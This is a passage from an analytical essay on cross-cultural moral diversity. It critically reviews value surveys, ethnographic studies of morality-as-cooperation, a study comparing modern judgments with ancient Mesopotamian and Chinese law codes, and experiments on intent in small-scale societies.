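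Country therefore seems to matter less for general values than for judgments about particular conduct, such as whether homosexuality is justifiable. One explanation is that people share general values but apply them differently because their religious beliefs differ. Another is that people agree on general values because those values are vague. Palikot and colleagues come close to the second explanation when they say that people everywhere would probably have agreed if asked whether they wanted a fulfilling sex life. Like Rachels, they suggest that every society has to care for its young but can do so under very different sexual rules. They thought of this explanation only after seeing their results, and they do not rate it above two others they offer.

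### Why some researchers see national cultures as far apart

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel also used the World Values Survey but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They place countries on a two-dimensional map of values, and wrote in 2010 that differences between nations "dwarf the differences within given societies". Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt (2013), in *Within and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe*, reply that this does not hold for European countries on Schwartz's values, where national averages differ little compared with individuals within each country.

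The two sides were partly measuring different things. Inglehart and Welzel's map relies on questions about God, abortion, homosexuality and respect for authority, which include some of the subjects countries differ on most. Schwartz's questionnaire asks mainly about general goals. Averaging also makes small national differences easier to see. Magun and colleagues describe a study in which Michael Minkov and Geert Hofstede grouped regions of the world by their average values and found that regions of the same country often ended up together. This can happen even when individuals in each region disagree widely, because their differences cancel out in an average of several hundred people, leaving what they have in common.

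Magun and colleagues compared whole patterns of answers instead of averages. They used a statistical method to sort 61,299 people in 33 countries into six types, each made up of people with similar priorities. All six types appeared in every country, though with nearly 1,900 respondents per country, even a type that made up only 1% of the population would usually appear. The types were more evenly represented in Nordic and Western European countries than in Mediterranean and post-communist ones. The largest type, with 38% of Europeans, consisted of people with the weakest preferences among the values. Many of the people a national average is supposed to represent may therefore have no very distinctive priorities.

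### What the intraclass correlation leaves out

A low ICC can occur either when people largely agree or when they are deeply divided within each country. Country explains little about how people rate the importance of family, because nearly everyone rates it highly. It would explain just as little about views on the death penalty if half the people in every country supported it and half opposed it.

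Random error also makes the ICC too low. People misread questions, answer carelessly, or would answer differently next week, and all of this counts as variation within countries. Suppose country accounts for 10% of the variance in answers to a question, but half the total variance is random error. Country would then account for 10/50, or 20%, of the variance in people's actual views. This matters for Palikot and colleagues' figures because they come from single questions. Differences in translation, or in how readily people choose the ends of a scale, can make the ICC too high.

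The most important limitation is that societies can differ greatly even when only a small share of the variance lies between them. For example, attitudes to some policy might follow bell curves of the same width in two equally large countries, A and B. The average is 0.3 standard deviations above a midpoint in A and 0.3 below it in B, where one standard deviation is the typical spread within each country. The variance within each country is 1 and the variance between them is 0.3², or 0.09. The ICC is therefore 0.09/1.09, or about 8%.

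Suppose that everyone above the midpoint supports the policy. About 62% of people in A do, compared with 38% in B, so under majority rule A adopts the policy and B rejects it. But a randomly chosen person from B will favour the policy more than a randomly chosen person from A about a third of the time.

The table repeats this calculation for other ICCs close to those above, although real answers do not follow perfect bell curves and the published ICCs come from many countries rather than two.

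| ICC | Subject with about this ICC | Support in A | Support in B | Chance that a random person from B is more favourable than one from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Personality traits | 56% | 44% | 42% |
| 9% | Science and technology | 62% | 38% | 33% |
| 17% | Migration | 67% | 33% | 26% |
| 26% | Religion | 72% | 28% | 20% |
| 31% | Sexuality | 75% | 25% | 17% |

Two very similar populations can still have different laws. Science Trends' *People from different countries age groups and with different formal education level* reports that about 86% of British participants' responses matched those of Polish participants. If both sets of answers follow bell curves of the same width, 57% of one group and 43% of the other could still be above the midpoint. The same research found large similarities between most groups of people, but smaller ones between countries than between age groups or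 levels of education.

The example deliberately favours the view that small differences matter, because the line between supporters and opponents falls exactly halfway between the two averages. If a different policy appealed only to people at least one standard deviation above that midpoint, 24% of people in A and 10% in B would support it, and both countries would reject it. Small differences in average values therefore produce opposite laws only on questions where both countries are closely divided.

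Looking at one question at a time can also make countries seem more alike than they are. Someone who saw a single answer could correctly guess whether a person came from A or B 62% of the time. If the countries differed by the same amount on ten unrelated questions, someone who saw all ten answers could guess correctly about 83% of the time. Answers to moral questions are usually related, so the real gain would be smaller. Still, two societies can have recognisably different moral outlooks even if no single value clearly separates them.

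### Confucius, Mozi and modern Americans

Schwitzgebel claims that moral outlooks differ more within ancient China and within the United States than between them. He chose ancient China because he thinks no other substantial tradition of written philosophy is culturally further from modern America. If even these two societies are morally similar, radical moral differences between other societies become less plausible.

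Schwitzgebel begins with the opening of the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius and his followers. It praises learning, friendship, patience, respect for elders and the habit of examining daily whether one has been trustworthy. American students do not find this baffling, and some dismiss it as trite. Schwitzgebel thinks they underestimate the book, but he takes their reaction as evidence that its morality is familiar. He argues that even the Confucian emphasis on parents is not foreign, because Americans also think people should care for their parents.

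Mozi disagreed with Confucius more sharply than most Americans would. He held that people should care about everyone equally, and no more about their own parents than about anyone else's. He rejected special loyalty to one's own state and ruler for the same reason, and wanted society to focus on providing everyone with food, clothing and shelter. The Daoists gave social obligations less importance and praised living in harmony with nature. Schwitzgebel sees a similar range of outlooks in the modern United States, and expects that a close look at other societies would also reveal internal disagreement about war, slavery and the position of women.

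One reply is that a society's morality also depends on which views its institutions enforce. A reader of Schwitzgebel's blog pointed out that some Americans think women belong in the home and some Saudis think women are men's equals. The two countries could therefore contain the same range of opinions while treating women very differently. Schwitzgebel agrees that the proportions of moral views, and which of them become institutions, make a huge difference to how people live, but his claim is about the range of views. In the example of countries A and B, the laws are also opposite even though every attitude found in one country exists in the other.

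Another reader added that how common a view is affects how people treat those who hold it. Someone whose belief is ordinary in one society may be considered wicked or insane in another, and be shunned or confined. A survey of individual opinions does not measure this difference in moral standing, although it is part of what it is like to live under a moral code.

The two societies compared also had a good deal in common. Both had writing, settled populations, private property and governments ruling large numbers of people, so they might have developed similar moral ideas to deal with similar problems. Critics therefore suggested the Mongols, Aboriginal Australians and the Aztecs as harder cases. Schwitzgebel replied that he distrusts many reports of radically alien moralities, because academics have reasons to present striking findings and to attribute one view to a whole people. His example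 is Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik of Uganda, which other scholars have heavily criticised. But he allows that some small societies without writing might have had radically different values.

His caution about anthropologists is reasonable, but his own evidence has a similar weakness. Only seven full-length philosophical texts survive from ancient China, and educated men wrote them. The texts prove that some Chinese thinkers disagreed about fundamental questions, but they do not show how many people followed Mozi or whether farmers and their wives had moral views like any philosopher's.

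### Whether culture is in people's minds or in their institutions

Fischer and Schwartz's results challenge the common definition of culture as a system of meanings that members of a society share. Hanel and colleagues drew the same conclusion from their study of examples of values, for definitions that equate a culture with a country. If most variation in values lies within countries, it is unclear what people in the same country share.

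Schwartz responded to this problem in *Rethinking the Concept and Measurement of Societal Culture in Light of Empirical Findings* (2014). He defined a society's culture as a system of values that lies outside individuals and underlies and justifies the society's institutions, and no longer as the values its members share. People experience this culture as pressure from their surroundings. For example, schools may reward obedience or originality, and employers may promote people for seniority or for outperforming their colleagues. Individuals react differently to this pressure because they differ in temperament, age, family and social position. On this definition, a society can have a strong common culture even if its members disagree widely about values.

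This explains why countries can feel very different to visitors even when surveys find that most variation lies within them. What counts as evidence for descriptive relativism also depends on whether we define a society's morality as what its institutions require or what its members believe. Saudi Arabia and the United States differ enormously in what their institutions require, but less in what their members believe, because each country contains many people who would agree with the other's laws.

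Neither definition is obviously right. One reason to count institutions is that people are subject to laws whether or not they agree with them. But a dictator or conqueror may impose institutions that most people reject, and a law may outlast the beliefs that produced it. In such cases, calling the law "the society's values" attributes the views of the powerful to everyone else. The more force a government needs to maintain an institution, the weaker that institution is as evidence of what people in the society value.

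### Whether societies are growing apart

An ICC applies to a particular time, and some of the differences between countries behind the recent figures are new. The psychologists Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev (2024) studied 40 questions that the World Values Survey had asked in all seven of its rounds, using answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. For each question, they calculated the standard deviation of the countries' average answers. The averages had moved further apart on 27 of the 40 questions.

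Countries diverged most on homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide, abortion and whether children should learn obedience. Between the first and last rounds, the standard deviation of the national averages grew by 141% for homosexuality, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for obedience. Because variance is the square of the standard deviation, the variance between countries in views on homosexuality became almost six times as large. If the variance within countries had stayed the same, this would have raised an ICC from 10% to 39%. Most of the divergence on these seven questions came before the last few rounds.

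The gap opened mainly because people in Western countries became more tolerant while average views in Asia and Africa changed little. Jackson and Medvedev illustrate this with Australia and Pakistan. On a scale from 0 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable), Australians' average rating of divorce rose from 0.45 to 0.74, while Pakistanis' rose only from 0.10 to 0.15. The change among Australians (0.29) was almost as large as the original gap between the two countries (0.35). The share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia but rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

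Countries can also diverge while moving in the same direction. Between 2000 and 2020, the average rating for homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Both populations became more accepting, yet the gap grew from 0.20 to 0.30. Over about the same period, the share of people who named responsibility as an important quality in a child rose from 19% to 52% in Hong Kong and fell from 53% to 47% in Canada, so the gap shrank from 34 percentage points to 5.

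Some of this divergence may be temporary. When nearly every society condemned homosexuality, national averages were all close to the bottom of the scale, so they could not differ much. Once a few societies became more accepting, the spread had to grow, and it would shrink again if the others followed. The divergence could also persist, since rising wealth was associated with more distinctive values in Europe but not in Asia or Africa. Forty years of data are not enough to tell which will happen.

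Jackson and Medvedev also conclude that neighbouring countries have become more alike. The standardised effect of geographical closeness on the similarity of two countries' values rose from 0.16 in the first round, which covered only 11 countries, to 0.35 in the last, which covered 52. Distance has therefore become a better predictor of difference, but this could be because neighbours converged or because distant countries moved apart. Rich countries also tended to resemble each other, as did countries with a similar religious make-up. Countries whose citizens agreed more with one another tended to differ more from the rest of the world.

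Some research finds convergence instead. *Are the World's National Cultures Becoming More Similar?* compared 18 countries in the late 1990s and the early 2010s, and reported a general shift towards the values of rich, individualist Western countries. It found that the qualities parents want in their children converged, though different traits changed in different ways. Its smaller set of countries and later starting date may partly explain why it conflicts with Jackson and Medvedev. In their data, countries that took part in all three decades diverged between the 1990s and the 2000s but not between the 2000s and the 2010s.

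Later work has supported the view that societies need not become more alike as they grow richer. Talhelm (2026), in *Is Modernization Widening Cultural Differences?*, also found that differences between countries grew from 1981 to 2017. He too used the World Values Survey, so this is not independent confirmation, but he also used census data from China. Rice farming traditionally required neighbours to share irrigation and labour, and Talhelm argues that it produced more collectivist communities than wheat farming did. Most Chinese people no longer farm, yet since the 1980s rice and wheat regions have grown further apart in their rates of divorce, living alone and three-generation households. In *Why globalization might be pushing cultures farther apart*, Talhelm suggests that money allows people to live as their culture already inclined them to. However, the census records practices rather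 than values, and a large household may reflect the price of housing as much as the value its members place on family.

Societies can also change considerably within a few years. *Cultural Churn* measures how far 71 countries moved between rounds of the World Values Survey, using an index that works much like an ICC for two groups across many questions. A score of 0 means the answers had the same distribution in both rounds. The average score was 0.004 for Canada, 0.014 for the United States, 0.031 for China, 0.075 for Egypt and 0.084 for Rwanda, which was the highest. Countries A and B, which adopted opposite laws, would score about 0.08 on a similar measure. Part of the change may come from differences in sampling or translation between rounds, although an index of careless answering was unrelated to the scores. Countries with faster economic growth generally changed more.

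Values also vary with education within countries, which affects how far surveys of students can be trusted. White and Muthukrishna (2026), in *Higher education predicts global cultural similarity to WEIRD countries*, compared more and less educated people in 95 countries, using answers from 268,992 people. LSE's *Higher education linked to Western cultural values worldwide* (2026) reports that in 70% of these countries, the more educated were significantly closer to Americans in their values. For instance, Russians with little education were culturally very distant from Americans, while those with degrees were much closer. More educated people were not similarly closer to people in China, Russia or India, and the researchers did not find the same pattern for income or social status.

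Surveys of students and teachers, including one of Fischer and Schwartz's three data sets, therefore probably underestimate the differences between countries. Muthukrishna's explanation is that school systems around the world still reflect their Western origins. If he is right, some of the agreement that surveys find today comes from modern schooling, and societies without such schools may have had less in common.

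## What ethnographies and ancient laws record as good and bad

Most societies that have ever existed were never surveyed, so scholars know about their values mainly from written laws and from ethnographies, which are descriptions of a society by outsiders who lived among its members. These sources cover many small-scale societies that surveys miss, but their information is second-hand. Unlike a survey, which records people's own answers, an ethnography records what an outsider noticed and thought worth writing down.

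### Morality as a set of solutions

The largest searches of ethnographies for shared morals so far have based their list of what to look for on a theory called morality-as-cooperation. It holds that moral rules are solutions, some evolved and some invented, to recurring problems of cooperation. The problems come from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each person's result depends on what others do. In a zero-sum game, one player can gain only what another loses. In a non-zero-sum game, the right combination of actions can leave everyone better off, but the players may fail to reach it. For example, two herders who share a well can both water their animals, or they can fight over it and both be hurt.

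Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, describe seven problems of this kind and a behaviour that helps solve each one. They predict that people will call all seven behaviours good wherever they occur. The table gives the predictions and the results of a test in 60 societies.

| Behaviour | Problem it helps to solve | Societies where it was called good | Passages calling it good |
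|---|---|---|---|
| Helping kin | How to share resources among relatives, who carry many of the same genes | 47 (78%) | 214 |
| Helping one's group | How to coordinate when everyone gains from acting together | 44 (73%) | 127 |
| Reciprocating | How to stop free riders, who take benefits and give nothing back | 43 (72%) | 151 |
| Being brave | How to settle a conflict by showing strength instead of fighting to the end | 32 (53%) | 101 |
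| Deferring to superiors | How the weaker side can give way before anyone is hurt | 35 (58%) | 133 |
| Dividing disputed resources | How to settle a conflict over something divisible | 9 (15%) | 17 |
| Respecting prior possession | How to settle a conflict over something that one side already holds | 54 (90%) | 218 |

Bravery and deference count as cooperative here on the reasoning that a fight to the death harms both sides more than a contest in which each displays its strength and the weaker one yields. This gives "cooperation" a very wide meaning. It includes obeying a chief, and a hierarchy counts as cooperative if it prevents fights, even when those at the bottom get little from it.

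The theory allows one kind of exception, in which people may call a cooperative act bad because it gets in the way of some larger form of cooperation. Loyalty among bank robbers is an example. People praise an employee who disobeys her boss to report a crime for the same reason.

### The test in sixty societies

Curry and colleagues used a standard sample of 60 societies, chosen at random within regions of the world, from the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographies whose paragraphs anthropologists have indexed by subject. Each society had to have at least 1,200 pages of reliable material and at least one trained ethnographer who had lived there for more than a year and knew the language. Neighbouring peoples borrow from each other, so ten similar neighbours may amount to one piece of evidence. Spreading the sample widely reduces this problem, known as Galton's problem.

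The researchers collected the paragraphs indexed under "ethics" or "norms" and searched the archive for moral words such as "duty" and "virtue" combined with words for the seven behaviours. This produced 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources, published between 1704 and 2009. Two of the researchers read them all, marked whether each presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad, and found 1,426 relevant paragraphs. A third person, who did not know the hypothesis, coded these independently, and the three discussed their differences until they agreed.

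Curry and colleagues found 962 moral verdicts on the seven behaviours in 761 paragraphs, and 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft because it showed that the thief did not fear others' aggression. Seven other passages about Chuuk described respect for property as good. The researchers interpret the exception as respect for strength overriding respect for property.

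They contrast their result with John Locke's claim in 1690 that almost every moral rule was somewhere "slighted and condemned by the general fashion of whole societies". On these seven behaviours, the record supports Locke's opponents. If many societies despised people for helping their relatives or repaying their debts, some sign of it should have turned up in 600,000 words.

The table covers seven behaviours in 60 societies, which makes 420 combinations. The researchers found a favourable verdict in 264 of them and no verdict in the other 156. Only the Libyan Bedouin and the Hokkien of Taiwan had favourable verdicts on all seven behaviours, while the Somali and the Khasi of India had just one. Societies with more paragraphs in the archive tended to have favourable verdicts on more of the behaviours (a correlation of .43), so many of the gaps probably reflect thin records. Fairness was rare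 partly because the coders counted it only when people divided something to settle or prevent a dispute. They left out plenty of praise for sharing in general because they often could not tell whether the sharing was with kin, friends or anyone at all.

### Why almost every verdict was favourable

A result of 99.9% is reason to check how easily the test could have come out differently. Under the coding instructions, the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval. A passage describing who owns which field could therefore count in the theory's favour, even if it didn't report that anyone considered ownership a moral matter. Many of the English words involved also express approval or disapproval. "Bravery" means facing danger in a way the speaker admires, and "theft" means taking what one should not. If a people approved of seizing their neighbours' cattle, an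 ethnographer might well call it raiding, and a search for "steal" and "thief" could miss it.

This makes the test easier to pass than it looks, but ethnographers could still have reported that some people thought it shameful to favour a brother. The coders were looking for such reports. They sometimes disagreed about whether a paragraph contained a moral judgement, but never about whether the judgement was favourable.

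A bigger difficulty is that the seven categories are broad. "Reciprocity" includes both taking revenge for an injury and forgiving people who apologise, so a society that expects a man to kill his brother's killer and one that expects him to accept an apology can both count as valuing reciprocity. Societies often differ on revenge. Among the earlier studies that Curry and colleagues list, one found that 48 of 80 societies prescribed revenge, and another found that 90 of 168 considered vengeance by a victim's kin legitimate. "Fairness" likewise covers both equal shares and shares in proportion to work, which Atari and colleagues treat as separate concerns.

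The categories also don't specify whom the rules protect. The coders' example for property was to refrain from stealing "from your group at least", so a people who robbed everyone else could still qualify. Curry and colleagues mention that societies varied considerably in who could own what, and they list other people among the things owned. A slaveholding society would pass the property test because it punished those who stole slaves, and its praise for obedient slaves would count as respect for superiors. Sparta and the Aztec state would also pass easily, since both honoured bravery and loyalty.

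The theory predicts that people will call group loyalty good, including favouring their own group over others. If every people holds that value, two neighbouring peoples at war will each praise their own fighters for killing the other's. They share a value in one sense, but they disagree about who ought to win and whose death matters.

### When the goods conflict

Curry and colleagues acknowledge that their coders recorded whether a moral was present but could not measure how much weight people gave it. Their impression from reading the material was that societies ranked the seven morals differently. Societies differed on whether family or the wider group came first, and some peoples had an overwhelming duty of revenge, while others put the peace of the group above it. The researchers also noted 18 passages, besides the one from Chuuk, in which two of the morals conflicted, and half of these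 conflicts were between family and group.

In a comment published with the paper, the philosopher David Wong gives an example from ancient China. Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. Xunzi, a later Confucian, said that a son should follow what is right rather than his father when the two conflict. Both men valued family and condemned theft. Wong doubts that any framework shows a single correct answer to every serious conflict of this kind, and prefers pluralism, a position between strict universalism and extreme relativism. He also thinks the idea of "cooperation" may be too vague to determine which form of it suits a society's circumstances.

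Morality-as-cooperation predicts that societies will rank values differently. People who depend on relatives for nearly everything should put family first, while those who trade with strangers should care more about fair dealing. Curry and colleagues suggest that this may be why duties to kin, group and elders appeared more often than fairness. But the 2019 study did not test this idea, and because the record has gaps, how often a value appears in it is a poor guide to how highly people ranked it. Like the value surveys, the ethnographic record suggests that societies recognise many of the same goods but gives little evidence of how they choose between them.

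### Counting words in 256 societies

Reading thousands of paragraphs takes a long time, so Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) later automated the task in *Moral universals*. They compiled lists of English words associated with each moral, with separate lists for virtues and vices. For heroism, the virtues included "gallant" and the vices included "cowardly". They started with words that they and five colleagues thought of, added related words from a database, and removed words that did not belong. A program then counted the listed words in 9,653 paragraphs about ethics from 256 societies, including the original 60.

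To check the method, the researchers compared its results with the earlier hand coding. They report that it correctly predicted whether a moral was present about 80% of the time. This figure overstates how well the method worked. Human coders had found the family moral in only 138 of the 2,436 paragraphs compared, so a program that always answered "absent" would have been right 94% of the time while missing all 138. The researchers' program flagged 579 paragraphs for family, 110 correctly and 469 wrongly. Agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing, ranged from .08 for fairness to .25 for family.

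The false alarms also inflate the figures for whole societies.

| Moral | 60 societies, coded by hand | The same 60, coded by program | 196 other societies, coded by program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78% | 88% | 78% |
| Group | 73% | 95% | 88% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 69% |
| Bravery (the program also counted generosity) | 53% | 92% | 78% |
| Deference | 58% | 92% | 81% |
| Fairness | 15% | 58% | 43% |
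| Property | 90% | 85% | 76% |

Alfano and colleagues argue that the program probably makes similar errors in both sets of societies, because moral words are about equally frequent in both. They conclude that the seven morals are roughly as common in the 196 additional societies as in the original 60. This is plausible, but nobody has checked the assumption about errors by hand in the new societies. The method also cannot distinguish approval from disapproval, so "helping your family is good" and "helping your family is bad" would get the same score. It can therefore show that ethnographers wrote about family duties almost everywhere, which few people would have doubted.

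The frequency of moral words differed somewhat between regions. Words about heroism differed most, making up 0.91% of the text on European societies and 0.27% of the text on North American ones. Words about deference were most frequent in the text on Oceania (0.38%) and least frequent in the text on South America (0.13%). Region accounted for less than 6% of the variation between paragraphs, even for heroism. There were also small differences by way of life, with heroism words most frequent for pastoralists and family words most frequent for intensive farmers. Some of these differences may reflect what ethnographers went to each place to study, since someone who goes to the Greek mountains to write about honour will use that word often.

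The passages that Alfano and colleagues read themselves are more informative than their counts. Several describe people admiring theft, so the Chuuk report was not an isolated case. Among the Bedouin, taking an enemy's cattle was a source of pride. On Wogeo, an island off New Guinea, when youths robbed another village's gardens, their relatives treated it as a good joke and proof of courage. The victims in these two cases were outsiders, so the cases may show only that the rule against theft applied within the group. The Pashtun of northern Pakistan are harder to explain this way, because parents encouraged children to steal from other houses and from each other, and regarded success as a sign of self-reliance. Greek shepherds, even the victims, admired an animal thief who wasn't caught, though they still considered the theft illegal.

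Two passages described peoples who seemed to lack one of the morals. An ethnographer wrote that the !Kung San of southern Africa attached no value to fighting and had no ideal of brave, aggressive manhood, and that their heroes were healers. The passage does not rule out that they admired courage in the face of illness or wild animals. Another wrote that the Navajo regarded help as free and recognised no moral duty to repay it, but a different ethnographer had reported that they insisted on repaying every debt. The disagreement is a reminder that each passage is one observer's interpretation.

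Alfano and colleagues think that in such cases morals compete with each other, and nobody rejects a moral outright. That fits the Greek shepherds well but the !Kung less well, since they seem not to have prized fighting courage in the first place. The theory predicts only that no society will call bravery bad, so indifference does not count against it. But if condemnation can also always be put down to some competing form of cooperation, it is hard to say what would count as a counterexample.

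### Morals that seem to have nothing to do with cooperation

The psychologist Paul Bloom made a similar complaint in a comment on the 2019 paper, asking whether utilitarians who deny that kinship has special moral weight, or anarchists who reject deference, would count against the theory. Curry and colleagues replied that their survey had looked for such views and found none, so such views are probably outliers. The reply is fair for claims about whole societies, but an archive organised by society is a poor place to find dissenters. An ethnographer who spent a year in Mozi's China and summed up what "the Chinese" thought about parents would probably have left out Mozi's demand for equal care.

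Bloom's other objection is that the theory explains only part of morality. People everywhere care how others treat the dead, and they make moral rules about sex that seem to have little to do with cooperation. Bloom writes that when people are outraged at a man who has sex with a pig, they are hardly upset that he is a bad cooperator. The psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban add as examples the Hindu prohibition on killing cows and the widespread ban on selling one's own kidney, which prevents a trade that both sides want. They think people often keep moral rules that leave everyone worse off.

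Curry and colleagues reply that much of sexual morality may be about cooperation. Infidelity breaks an exchange between partners, eloping defies one's elders, and seducing someone's spouse ignores prior possession. They say that cows may be protected because Hindus see them as family, as a symbol of the group, as deserving gratitude or as a sign of wealth. Some of these suggestions may be right, but a theory that allows four untested explanations for one food taboo could probably have explained the opposite taboo as well. Curry and colleagues also suggest that an unburied corpse endangers public health. This would explain why people dispose of bodies, but not why Herodotus's Greeks and Callatians were horrified by each other's methods.

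The gap matters for relativism because the theory may best explain the morals on which societies agree most. Curry and colleagues cite an analysis by Weeden and Kurzban of World Values Survey data from about 90 countries. Country accounted for 9% of the variation in judgments about cooperative matters such as lying, and for 22% in judgments about sexual and reproductive matters such as homosexuality. This fits the more recent finding that opinions on sex and religion vary most between countries. A search for seven cooperative behaviours will therefore tend to make moral codes look more alike than a search that also covered sex, purity and the gods. Curry and colleagues found material on chastity, purity and what gods and ancestors expect, but left it for later research.

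Bloom also suggests that every society considers it wrong to hit someone without provocation, and that this rule may be more central to morality than bravery or property. Curry and colleagues deny that harm is a basic moral category. They expect people to condemn harm that damages cooperation, approve of it as punishment or self-defence, and regard it as neutral in some conflicts between groups. If they are right, a universal morality of cooperation includes no general protection for strangers.

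### Asking people what makes someone good

Researchers can avoid relying on old ethnographies by asking people directly. Anthropologists asked people at eight field sites, from foragers to people who buy everything they need, what makes a person good or bad, and compared the answers to find shared and local themes. Because people used their own words, the researchers did not have to decide in advance which virtues to look for. But people tend to mention whatever comes to mind first, and may leave out rules so obvious that no one around them breaks them.

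The same researchers then had participants play a game in which they could secretly break the rules to favour some people over others. Those who had mentioned honesty or dishonesty were only slightly more likely to play fairly. Naming a virtue, even unprompted, is therefore weak evidence of how someone will behave.

### Modern judgments and ancient penalties

Laws have an advantage over ethnographies as evidence, because members of the society wrote them. They also set a penalty for each offence, which gives some idea of how serious the lawmakers thought it was. Earlier research found that ordinary people's views of how serious crimes are roughly match the penalties in modern law. But the people and the laws in that research came from similar modern societies, so the match might reflect shared culture.

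Sznycer and Patrick describe in *Hammurabi in the genome* a study they published in 2020 to get round this problem. They used the Laws of Eshnunna, a Mesopotamian code from about 3,800 years ago, and the Tang Code, a Chinese code from about 1,400 years ago. The University of Central Florida's *New study offers clues to origin of laws* reports that the participants came from the United States and India, and that each rated offences from one of these codes or from Pennsylvania's modern criminal code. They saw the offences without the penalties, and some set a fine for each offence while others set a prison sentence. The Conversation's *Intuitions about justice are a consistent part of human nature across cultures* adds that the offences from Eshnunna included biting out a man's eye and seizing a boat by fraud, and that the researchers excluded anyone who had attended law school.

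In both ancient codes, offences that participants judged more serious tended to carry heavier penalties. Sznycer and Patrick call the match imperfect but substantial. They conclude that lawmakers everywhere draw on intuitions about justice that are part of human nature, and that these intuitions combine universal principles with settings that vary by culture.

The results show that people can judge the seriousness of offences in a very foreign legal code better than chance, but this may not require an inborn sense of justice. Losing an eye is worse than losing some money in any society, so lawmakers and participants may agree because they have all learned from experience which injuries are serious.

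The choice of codes may also have contributed to the agreement. Sznycer and Patrick needed penalties they could place on a single scale, so they ruled out codes that mixed punishments such as exile and burning. From Eshnunna they used offences punishable by fines. This was sensible, but it is unclear whether modern people would agree as well with codes whose punishments cannot all be compared.

Participants also judged only acts that the ancient lawmakers had made crimes, so they could not add an offence that the code had left out, such as owning a slave. And a correlation reflects how serious offences are relative to one another, not how harsh a code is overall. The Tang penalty for beating someone to death in a brawl was strangulation, or a fine of 120 *chin* of copper. A modern participant who gave the same offence ten years in prison could still correlate perfectly with the Tang lawmakers'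 punishments, as long as she punished less serious offences proportionately less.

The largest disagreement that Sznycer and Patrick mention concerns rank. Under the Tang Code, a master who killed an innocent slave faced one year of penal servitude or a fine of 20 *chin*, a sixth of the fine for killing someone in a brawl. The participants thought killing the slave was a very serious crime. The Laws of Eshnunna also based payments on the victim's status. If a man had been warned that his ox was dangerous and it then gored someone to death, he owed 40 shekels of silver for a free man and 15 for a slave.

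A correlation can be high despite a single disagreement of this kind. Suppose that participants and lawmakers ranked 20 offences in the same order, except that participants put killing a slave first and lawmakers put it last. The ranks for that offence would differ by 19 places and those for each other offence by one, so Spearman's coefficient would be 1 − (6 × 380)/(20 × 399), or about .71. Most researchers would call this strong agreement, although the two groups would disagree completely about whether a slave's life was worth protecting.

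## The same dilemmas and games put to people in many societies

Ethnographies and law codes record what societies condemned, but each describes different acts in its own terms. In an experiment, researchers can describe the same act to everyone, change one detail and see how the judgments change. They might tell half the people in a village that a man took a stranger's bag on purpose, and the other half that he mistook it for his own. If the first group judges him more harshly, intention matters there. This method also reduces a problem with questionnaires. Some people avoid the ends of a rating scale, but they will do so whichever story they hear, so the difference between the two groups' ratings is more reliable evidence than either rating alone.

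The results bear on whether people everywhere respond to the same features of an act and rank cases in the same order, for example by judging deliberate theft worse than taking something by mistake. They also bear on how much each feature counts, since one society may judge the deliberate theft far worse and another only slightly worse.

### Accidents and intentions

Courts and ordinary people in the West usually treat an accident much more leniently than a deliberate injury. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, tested whether people elsewhere do the same. They interviewed 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale, including Hadza foragers in Tanzania, Himba cattle herders in Namibia, and villagers who fish and garden on Yasawa Island in Fiji. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa,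 a village in Ukraine.

The stories involved four wrongs: hitting someone, poisoning a village well, stealing a bag and breaking a food taboo. In one version of each story the person acted deliberately, and in another by accident. Two other versions didn't state the person's intention but gave him either a reason to do it or a reason not to. Participants rated on five-point scales how bad the act was, how much punishment or reward the person deserved, and what others would think of him. The deliberate version and the version with a reason to act had similar effects, so the researchers combined them as "high intent" and compared them with the other two.

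Across all ten societies, high intent multiplied the odds of a harsher judgment by about five. For example, if 50% of people judged a low-intent story with at least a certain severity (odds of 1 to 1), about 83% would judge the high-intent story that severely (5 to 1). The multiplier was about 20 for theft and 7 for poisoning the well, but only 1.5 for the food taboo.

Societies varied widely around this average. Intent mattered most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and had no significant overall effect in Yasawa or among the Himba. In these last two societies and among the Hadza, intent made little or no difference to judgments of theft and poisoning, even though participants across the ten societies considered these the most harmful of the four acts. In Barrett and colleagues' statistical model, a society one standard deviation below the average would have a multiplier of about 3, and one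 the same distance above it about 8. In the model, then, intent matters nearly everywhere, but to very different degrees.

With about 32 people per society, each comparison for a single wrong in one society has roughly sixteen people in each group. A study this small can easily miss a modest effect, so the lack of a significant effect among the Himba does not mean that they ignore intentions.

A second set of stories supports this caution. In each one a man hit someone, sometimes with an excuse. People in virtually every society, even Yasawa, judged him much less harshly if he was defending himself, or if the person he hit was in the way of a bucket he needed to put out a fire. Insanity, or the mistaken belief that he was breaking up a real fight, largely excused him in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa but not at all in Yasawa. No society excused a man who sincerely believed, unlike the rest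 of his community, that hitting a weak person to toughen him up was praiseworthy. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a weak form of moral objectivism, the view that moral truth does not depend on anyone's opinion, might be nearly universal. The story supports something narrower, because the man could be wrong by his community's standards even if no other moral standards exist.

### Whether everyone was judging the same act

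The anthropologist and cognitive scientist Dan Sperber doubts the answers can be compared across cultures at all. In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* (Cognition and Culture), he argues that words such as "bad person", "on purpose" and "punishment" probably do not mean the same thing in ten languages. He suspects the Yasawans may have thought it proper to point to the middle of the scale regardless of the story. He also notes that the stolen bag belonged to a stranger. Nearly all Yasawans know each other, and earlier research found they consider it more acceptable to steal from tourist resorts than from fellow villagers.

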